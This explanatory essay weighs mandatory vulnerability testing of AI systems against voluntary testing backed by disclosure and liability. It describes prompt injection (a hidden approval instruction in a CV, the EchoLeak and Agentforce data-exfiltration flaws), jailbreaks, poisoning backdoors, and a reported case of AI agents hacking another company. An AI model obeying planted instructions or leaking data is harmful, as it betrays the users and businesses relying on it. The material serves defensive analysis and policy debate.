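# Mandatory vulnerability testing of AI systems: the case for a legal requirement and the obstacles in practice

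## What a vulnerability in an AI system is and how it is tested for

Mandatory vulnerability testing is a proposed legal duty for whoever builds or runs an AI system to attack it at regular intervals, or have someone else do so, and then repair the weaknesses found. The European Union's AI Act already requires something similar, called "adversarial testing", from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Some opponents of a general duty would leave testing to the companies and rely on disclosure and liability. Others would rather have a regulator approve systems before release, or limit what the systems may do. Much of the dispute depends on technical facts about what these weaknesses are and what a test can find out about them.

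A vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that lets someone make it act against its intended use or reveal information it should protect. For example, a shop's chatbot is vulnerable if a stranger can get it to reveal other customers' addresses. Ordinary errors, such as misstating the shop's opening hours, are faults but not vulnerabilities. Vulnerability testing means deliberate, authorised attempts to find vulnerabilities.

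### The main kinds of weakness

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the fullest public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Some attacks use an input crafted to cause an error. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the security of AI systems, defines an adversarial example as an input that differs slightly from what the system would normally receive but produces very different and unwanted behaviour. The usual example is a stop sign that an image classifier labels as a speed limit sign. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi's *AVISE* (2026) notes that a small printed sticker on an object can be enough to cause a classifier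 to make such an error.

Chatbots introduced other weaknesses, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as building a weapon. Prompt injection targets the instructions a model works under. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who types something that makes a shop's chatbot disregard or disclose the shop's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker never accesses the system but plants instructions in material it will later process, so the victim can be a user who did nothing unusual. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve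 it for interview.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training or before a company adopts the model. Data poisoning is tampering with the training material. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of those addresses and replace their content. This can create a backdoor, such as a phrase that switches off the model's safeguards whenever it appears. Model poisoning is altering the model itself, perhaps by adding a hidden trigger and then publishing the model free for other companies to build on. Such triggers can survive further training by those companies.

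Last come attacks that extract something secret. By questioning a hospital's model, an attacker might work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and so whether that person was a patient. Attackers can also recover text from the training data, or use a long series of queries to reconstruct details of the model itself, which may be a company's most valuable property. (There are also attacks that merely slow a system down or put it out of action.)

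### Why there is often no faulty line to correct

David C wrote the post to warn against treating these weaknesses like the software flaws that security specialists have dealt with for decades. The post compares them with SQL injection, a flaw nearly thirty years old in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database carries them out. Programmers prevent this by sending their own commands and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat any of that text as a command.

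A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark off the untrusted part, or train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying technology still does not make this distinction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was, and that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

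Vulnerabilities in AI models, including but not limited to prompt injection, are harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software, where a programmer can rewrite the faulty line of code. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a vast number of numerical parameters until the outputs are satisfactory. If hidden text in a CV can manipulate a model, there is no line of code that developers can delete to stop it. They can train the model further, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict what the surrounding system lets it do. The algorithms in common use have no mathematical proof of security, and Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences as measures that people adopt because they appear to work, so a new kind of attack may get past them.

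The same model can also respond differently to the same input, refusing on one run and complying on another, which is why Lempinen and colleagues hold that a single test run is not enough. A software engineer can usually reproduce a bug, patch it and confirm that it is gone, but someone testing a model can often report only how frequently the failure occurred before and after the repair.

Those frequencies can fall a long way, though. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) as 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the previous version and 16.5% for the best model from any other company. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that no attack succeeded in a separate set of 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web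 browser. These results don't refute David C, since 2% is not zero and a low rate does not create the missing boundary, but "unfixable" is a poor word for a weakness that a developer has reduced this much.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose an online furniture shop runs an agent, a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. The agent reads customers' e-mails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to €200. The shop rents the model from a large AI company and hires testers.

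Testers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what means they have. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) breaks this into a criterion of success, a range of attacker goals, and the conditions of the attack. For the shop, the attacker is an outsider with an ordinary e-mail account who wants either money or other customers' details. The criterion has to be exact, such as "the payment system records a refund that shop policy forbids" rather than "the agent misbehaves". The testers also write down what they leave out, such as dishonest staff and poisoned training data.

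Next they decide how much access the testers will have. In a "black-box" test, the testers can only send e-mails and read the replies, as any customer could. A "grey-box" test might also give them the agent's written instructions and the name of the model. In a "white-box" test they know everything about the system, including the model's parameters, its training data and the defences around it. Black-box tests come closest to what most attackers can do, while white-box tests show how the system would fare against the worst-case attacker. The furniture shop cannot offer a white-box test on its own, because the parameters belong to the AI company.

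The testers make these attempts on a copy of the system with invented customers and no real money. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes a suitable design in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the material the agent must handle. Here the legitimate task is to answer a complaint about a late sofa, and the complaint contains a planted instruction to pay a refund. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The testers start with known attacks and then try adaptive ones, which they adjust to this agent's defences. They run each attack several times.

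A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, must then decide which attempts succeeded. It will make mistakes. The automated judge that Lempinen and colleagues built for jailbreak tests was right 92% of the time. The verdict also depends on what the judge examines. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper on a public attack contest, highlights attacks that leave no trace in the agent's final reply while the harmful action goes ahead. The shop's testers should therefore read the payment log, because a courteous e-mail about the sofa doesn't show that the attack failed.

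The usual summary of the scores is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. The judge gives each attempt a 1 or a 0, and the rate is the average:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If testers run 40 scenarios five times each and 14 of the 200 attempts succeed, the success rate is 7%. But if those 14 successes are spread across ten scenarios, testers could just as honestly report a rate of 25%, because a quarter of the scenarios had at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies differ in this way in what they count, so two published rates may not measure the same thing.

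Test results can depend more on the conditions than on the model. The news outlet VentureBeat reported results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The choice of attacks has a similar effect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest in which about 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks worked, or roughly 3%. On a benchmark then assembled from successful attacks, the rate was close to 100%.

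A useful report therefore gives the test conditions along with the number, and separates the findings by consequence. Of the 14 successful attacks in the shop's test, perhaps 12 got the agent to confirm that a named person had placed an order, and two got it to move money. CAISI recommends this kind of breakdown because an average over trivial and serious harms hides the serious ones. The report also has to include enough detail for the people who will fix the system. After the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the researchers gave each AI company the attack data on its own models.

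To fix the vulnerability, the shop could ask the AI company to train the model further, or it could put a filter in front of the model. David C puts more trust in limits outside the model. An ordinary program could check that the order exists, pay only to the card the customer used, and pass any payment above €50 to staff. Planted instructions might still influence the model, but the attacker would gain little.

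The testers then repeat the old attacks, try new ones, and check that honest customers still get their refunds. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) regard testing without this loop (record the problem, rank it, repair it, verify the repair) as mere performance. Anthropic has published an example for its browser agent. Attacks on the version that used Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.6% of the time with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The attacks came from Anthropic's own program, which combined techniques already known to work, so the lower figure does not cover methods that nobody had yet thought of. Good results also do not last. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) advise repeating the tests, especially when the application's structure changes.

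### Other tests with similar names

"Testing", "evaluation", "red teaming" and "audit" would be quite different jobs on the furniture shop's agent, though laws and news reports often use the terms interchangeably.

| Activity | Question | What it would involve at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability testing | Can someone make the AI system act against its intended use, or reveal secrets? | Sending e-mails with planted instructions and reading the payment log |
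| Capability evaluation | What is the model able to do? | Checking whether the rented model can find flaws in software |
| Penetration test | How far could an intruder get into the whole computer system? | Trying to reach the order database through the network, the website or a staff password |
| Audit | Does the organisation follow its stated rules? | Asking for the test records and checking who approved the repairs |

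People most often confuse vulnerability testing with capability evaluation, partly because companies publish the two together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with evaluations under the company's policy on severe risks and also includes prompt injection results. The two kinds of testing are related through jailbreaks, because a dangerous capability matters more if anyone can get past the safeguards around it. But neither can replace the other. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and the more capable models were not consistently more robust.

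Red teaming is a form of open-ended vulnerability testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming in AI has narrowed to testing the model by itself, when many weaknesses are in the system around it. At the shop, for example, no ordinary program checked the order or the card before the agent paid a refund, and no test of the rented model alone would have found that weakness.

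A penetration test covers the wider computer system but may not test the model at all, so the shop could have well-defended servers and still have an agent that pays anyone who puts the right sentence in a complaint. An audit might also miss this, because it may not involve an attack. An auditor can pass the shop after finding that every form was signed and every procedure followed.

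## The case for requiring regular tests by law

The proposal predates most of the systems it would now cover. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, urged US regulators to make organisations protect their AI systems against attack. The main worries then were self-driving cars misreading stop signs with tape on them and social network filters missing terrorist propaganda.

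### Comiter's compliance programmes

Comiter called the idea "AI security compliance" and modelled it on the security standard for businesses that handle card payments. It begins before anyone builds the system, with an "AI suitability test" of five questions: what value the system would add, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without the system, and whether something other than AI could do the job. The answers might favour full use of AI, use under human supervision, or no AI at all.

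An organisation that went ahead would have to guard its training data and models against theft. It would also have to watch for signs that someone was preparing an attack, such as a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. It would write a plan for responding to attacks, and keep a map of which systems share data or models, so that when one was compromised it would know which others were at risk.

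These rules would bind government bodies, companies that sell AI to them, and private companies whose systems could cause severe public harm under attack. Everyone else could choose whether to comply, because Comiter did not want to disrupt innovation. Existing regulators would run the programmes in their own fields, and after an attack they could be more lenient with a company that had made an honest effort.

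A suitability test does not require anyone to attack the system. Comiter says only that organisations "may wish" to try red teaming when they estimate the damage, and calls for research into standard security tests for AI, comparable to safety tests for cars. The card industry's standard requires a penetration test at least once a year, but Comiter did not adopt that requirement and sets no fixed interval for suitability tests. Comiter does recommend that operators and regulators apply the suitability test retroactively to systems in use, and in some cases take the most vulnerable offline until they are updated, which is the closest the proposal comes to a duty to test such systems.

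One reason may be that Comiter, like David C six years later, thought these weaknesses were inherent in how the algorithms learn. If nobody can repair a system, an organisation mainly needs to decide how far to rely on it, and it can do much of that without attacking the system. Regular test attacks make more sense once developers can measure a system's resistance and improve it, as Anthropic did with its browser agent.

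### The argument in six steps

Put together, the supporters' argument for a testing duty runs like this:

1. Attackers probe AI systems in use, whether or not the owner does.
2. Much of the harm from a successful attack falls on people who would not be paying for the test.
3. Buyers cannot see how secure a system is, so they do not reward the companies that test well.
4. Systems and attacks both change after release, so a test result goes out of date.
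5. A company that tests voluntarily can stop.
6. Therefore the law should require tests at regular intervals, and the repair of what they find.

Few people would dispute the first step of the argument today. Comiter had to defend it in 2019, because attacking an image classifier took some expertise. He cited deepfakes, which amateurs made in large numbers once someone had packaged the method in an app. Chatbots further reduced the skill an attacker needs, since anyone who can write an e-mail can plant an instruction for a chatbot in it.

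The second step is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. In the furniture shop example, with invented numbers, a yearly test costs €30,000 and cuts the chance of a serious breach that year from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost the shop €200,000 and its customers €800,000.

expected saving = fall in the chance of a breach × loss from a breach

For the shop alone, the test saves 0.06 × €200,000, or €12,000, which is less than it costs. For the shop and its customers together, it saves 0.06 × €1,000,000, or €60,000, which is twice its cost. A shop that counts only its own savings will therefore skip a test that is worth doing overall.

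The shop would pay for the test without a law if it stood to lose more than €500,000 itself. It would also pay if a court could make it compensate its customers in full, so this argument supports liability about as well as a legal duty to test. The duty works better than liability where customers would never find out which company leaked their details, or where the company could not afford to compensate them.

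*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the largest AI developers, whose systems affect users, investors and insurers who have little ability to scrutinise them. Most of that paper, though, is about the third step. If two companies offer the shop an agent, both demonstrations will look fine, so the company that spent heavily on security has higher costs but no visible advantage. The sellers may not know much more than the shop does. A Lawfare article on a workshop of specialists concluded that knowledge of how to secure AI lags far behind its adoption.

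Some companies publish their test results voluntarily, but they choose the test conditions, which can decide the result, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. ZEW's *AI Act*, a proposal from an economic research institute in Mannheim, says that most big developers claim to do red teaming but have no standard method, so the results are hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. They don't think publication alone can solve this, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that independent auditors review the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

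This is a good argument for outside checks, but several of the paper's authors have an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that assess AI systems, one of which is an insurance business. The paper also does not rely mainly on a legal duty. Its recommendations include accreditation for auditors, clearer insurance cover and audit requirements in government purchasing.

On the fourth step, Brundage and colleagues warn in the same paper that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The shop might pass its test on Monday and give the agent access to supplier accounts on Thursday. That would be a reason to test again after the change, but hardly a reason to require a test on a fixed date each year. They would use periodic deep assessments for slow-changing things such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident,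 and automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

Supporters have less evidence for the fifth step. US companies are free to stop testing, but that does not show that they do. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to advanced models and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose American AI Security Act would have the government examine powerful models before release, argues that voluntary testing is no substitute. Brundage and colleagues rely on the record of other industries, where they say companies that assessed themselves had mixed results.

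The argument also depends on compulsory tests finding the weaknesses that matter and getting them repaired. Otherwise, the law might lead to a lot of testing without making AI systems much more secure.

### Two flaws that outsiders found

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's e-mails, files and chats. An attacker only had to send an employee an ordinary-looking e-mail with instructions in it. When the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that e-mail along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential material into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then try to load the image, which would send the material to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything or even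 open the e-mail.

Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, about four months after the report, and the flaw became public in June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

Another security company, Noma Security, told Salesforce in July 2025 about a similar flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce system that businesses use to run AI agents on their customer records. An attacker could type instructions into the description box of a public enquiry form on a business's website. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent could send sales contacts to an outside web address. Noma's researchers had bought that address for $5 after its registration lapsed, but Salesforce's software still trusted it. Salesforce closed this route in early September, about six weeks after the report, by limiting the addresses agents could send data to.

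No law specifically required anyone to test either product by attacking it. EU data protection law requires regular testing of security measures, but only in general terms. The AI Act's adversarial testing requirement took effect only in August 2025, and it covers models, while both flaws were in products built around a model.

The two cases fit the first three steps of the argument well. Businesses had already bought the flawed products and had no practical way of seeing the flaws, and some of the data at risk belonged to other people. The cases show less clearly that a law is needed, because outsiders found both flaws without one and the companies repaired them.

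A compulsory test also might not have caught EchoLeak. Microsoft already had a filter to detect planted instructions, but Aim's researchers worded their e-mail to get past it. A tester who tried only known attacks might well have passed Copilot, so a law would have been of much use here only if it required testers to adapt their attacks to the system's defences.

### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, with four colleagues, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require repeated outside checks of the companies that develop the most advanced models, with heavier duties for bigger companies.

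| Type of developer | Who falls into it | Repeated outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations | None, though the developer must publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework |
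| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | The yearly audit, plus assessments by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own rules. The verifier has the more demanding job of judging whether those rules, and the company's handling of the risks it detects, are good enough. The verifier must first get a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its proposed methods are adequate. The company must then give the verifier access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.

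Each report goes to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report. This partly addresses the concern about results going out of date.

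Verifiers also have a reason to report problems. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out.

However, the bill covers only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. The furniture shop's refunds fall far outside this definition. A leak like EchoLeak would normally fall outside it too, however many companies' documents were exposed.

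The bill doesn't require verifiers to attack the systems they assess, either. It would allow an assessment that consists of reading documents and interviewing staff. A sensible verifier would probably try some jailbreaks, because it can hardly judge the safeguards against weapons requests without them, and the Under Secretary could add such tests to the minimum requirements for assessments.

The narrow coverage is deliberate. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praises the bill for leaving start-ups alone and covering only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. EchoLeak was an attack on an AI system, but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* links many of that summer's bills to an attack by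 AI systems, in which agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face.

The bill's prospects are unclear. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Then the Democrats won the midterm elections. Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

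Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Utah lawmakers are considering making AI audits compulsory, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. RAND, a US research organisation, has outlined several ways to make AI developers meet security standards. In one, the government would enforce the standards on developers of high-risk models, and in another it would authorise developers for federal use, much as Comiter suggested.

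### What a testing duty has to specify

"Test your AI regularly" is not yet a rule that anyone could follow or enforce. A law would have to settle six things.

1. Which systems it covers. Comiter chose them by use and the FRONTIER Act by computing power and company size. EchoLeak and the Salesforce flaw were both in products built around a model, so a duty that stops at the model would miss weaknesses like these.

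2. When and how often to test. The law could set a date in the calendar, require a test after every significant change, or do both. If changes count, it has to define them. A new payment tool for the shop's agent surely qualifies, but a reworded instruction might not, even though it could matter just as much.

3. Who does the testing. It could be the company's own staff, a firm the company hires, or the government. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told the panel that Keith covered that lawmakers there are trying to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. ZEW would give separate, independent parties the jobs of organising the test, attacking the model and judging whether an attack worked. The developer would pay, and pay less when the testers found less, which gives it a reason to fix problems beforehand. It would also give the developer a reason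 to prefer lazy testers, so somebody else had better choose them.

4. By what method. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. For vulnerability testing, that means saying whether anyone has to attack the system at all, how much access they get, and whether they must adapt their attacks to its defences.

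5. What counts as passing. No successful attacks at all is too much to ask of most language models. A maximum attack success rate means little unless the law also fixes the conditions. The FRONTIER Act avoids numbers and asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a question on which two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

6. What must follow a finding. The law has to say who hears about it, how soon the company must repair the weakness, and what happens to the system until then. The FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for the company's written answer but none for the repair itself. A fixed limit of, say, 30 days would raise a problem of its own: Microsoft took about four months over EchoLeak, and the law would have had to say whether its customers could go on using Copilot in the meantime.

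## The case for voluntary testing backed by disclosure and liability

Opponents of a testing duty doubt that any legislature can settle those six things well. They would let each company decide what to test, how and how often. The law would require companies to publish how they manage risk and to report serious incidents, and it would let people who suffer harm sue. These opponents think companies will test better if nobody prescribes the test, and few of them consider testing a waste of money.

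### Why leave the method to the developer

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, so regulation should start with compulsory transparency. Comiter's report illustrates the danger. If Congress had turned the main worries of 2019 into a list of tests, companies might still be testing whether tape on a stop sign fools an AI system, and the list would have left out prompt injection, which nobody had yet named. Supporters of a duty reply that a law need not list attacks. It could require testers to adapt to a system's defences and leave the details to a standard that experts revise every year. That would keep the law up to date, but looser wording would make it easier for a company to choose an easy test.

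Developers also know their own models best. They have the parameters, the training data and the staff, and Anthropic's program for attacking its own browser agent shows how they can use these resources in testing. But outsiders found EchoLeak and the Salesforce flaw, and a model developer's expertise is little help when the weakness is in a product that another company built. A law could also let a company's own experts carry out the required test, so their expertise is a stronger reason to let them do the testing than to make it voluntary.

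A fixed test also encourages companies to do the minimum. Suppose a chatbot passes if fewer than 5% of 200 listed attacks succeed. The developer can train the model to resist those 200 and pass comfortably, with little improvement against attacks that aren't on the list. The money might have been better spent on an inventive tester. Supporters of mandatory testing answer that a minimum is still an improvement for a company that would otherwise do nothing, and that a regulator can change the attacks each time or keep them secret.

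Compulsory testing can also discourage candour, because a company that must give its results to an authority with the power to fine it has a reason to steer its testers away from the worst weaknesses. American aviation addresses this problem by protecting pilots who report their mistakes. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This is a good precedent for protecting companies that report problems, but a weaker one against compulsory testing, because the same regulator also certifies aircraft and requires airlines to inspect them.

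The last main argument is that mandatory testing would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A yearly test at €30,000 takes 3% of the revenue of a furniture shop with €1 million in sales, but 0.003% of the revenue of a chain with €1 billion. Legislators can exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does, but then those companies' customers go without the protection. A shared test of the most common shop agents would spread the cost, but each shop connects its agent to different tools, which a shared test might not cover.

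### What the US government tests by agreement

US federal policy is close to the voluntary view. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

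A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners are meant to use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have anything as good. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that this section must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance.

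Officials completed the detailed framework by early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios, in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define either criterion. The framework would limit which employees could use the model during the review and require a detailed log of everyone who did.

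Companies that were not invited did not know what was in the framework, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy. So a voluntary scheme can disadvantage small firms too. Even the companies in the room could not photograph the document, and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) describes them as more or less relying on memory. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A month later, a coalition was still asking the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

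Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training their models to do well on it, but that is no reason to hide the rules about who can take part.

These tests mostly measure how well models can hack, which matters for the dispute over a testing duty. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reports that a White House official described them as cybersecurity tests of the most advanced American models' hacking ability. They are not designed to show whether a stranger could trick a bank's chatbot into revealing an account number.

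Much the same is true of the agreements between AI developers and CAISI, the government centre that designed the agent-hijacking tests. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic that date from 2024. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators measure capabilities, because a refusal would hide what the model can do, but testing a model without a safeguard can't show how well that safeguard resists attack.

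CAISI also tests safeguards, and the arrangement gives some support to the argument about candour, because a company might well hesitate to give an unprotected model to an agency that could punish it for the results. No one has to fix what CAISI finds, since the agreements provide only for voluntary improvements. The centre also has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out, so a later administration could close it.

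It is hard to say how voluntary this cooperation is. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting them under export controls. It let them back after working with the company on their security. Developers that have cooperated since then may have done so willingly, but they also knew that the government could take their models off the market if they refused.

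On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes. The companies have since accepted dates of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards of internal control, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on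 Thursday* (2026).

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California has gone further by requiring disclosure while letting developers choose their tests. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for an alternative. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in September 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature described it as a "very light-touch approach".

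The law requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the developer must also publish a report with each new model, which includes the results of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

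New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same kind of framework and report. It sets a tighter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits. Congress may still override all three states' laws.

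Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, set out the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers who act early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts the companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The evidence can then inform stricter laws later, if the state needs them. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic.)

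This approach addresses the problem of speed, because a company can revise its framework as soon as testing methods improve. It also makes a voluntary promise enforceable by the state. But the company decides what to promise, so a developer that commits to one afternoon of jailbreak attempts before each release can easily comply, while a more ambitious competitor risks a penalty for falling short. Publication partly limits this problem, since journalists and customers can compare the two frameworks, but they need considerable expertise to judge the tests.

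Supporters of a testing duty also object to what these laws leave out. Both laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms. That definition is about as narrow as the FRONTIER Act's. Even the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fell outside the state reporting laws, according to Axios' report on incident reporting. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

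### How liability could do the work

The California Legislature did not expect disclosure to be enough, and wrote in its findings in SB 53 that safety would also depend on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Courts have long applied that idea in negligence cases, where the person harmed must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

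In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm

The furniture shop's €30,000 test cuts the chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost customers €800,000, so the test reduces their expected losses by €48,000 (0.06 × €800,000). That is more than the test costs, so the shop would be careless to skip it.

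If the shop tests, it pays €30,000 for the test and still has a 4% chance of losing €200,000 of its own money, so its expected cost is €38,000. It owes its customers nothing because it took reasonable care. If it skips the test, it can expect to lose €20,000 of its own money and pay €80,000 in compensation. Testing is therefore cheaper by €62,000. It stays cheaper as long as customers can expect to recover more than 22.5% of their losses, so liability can give the shop a financial reason to test even if many victims never sue.

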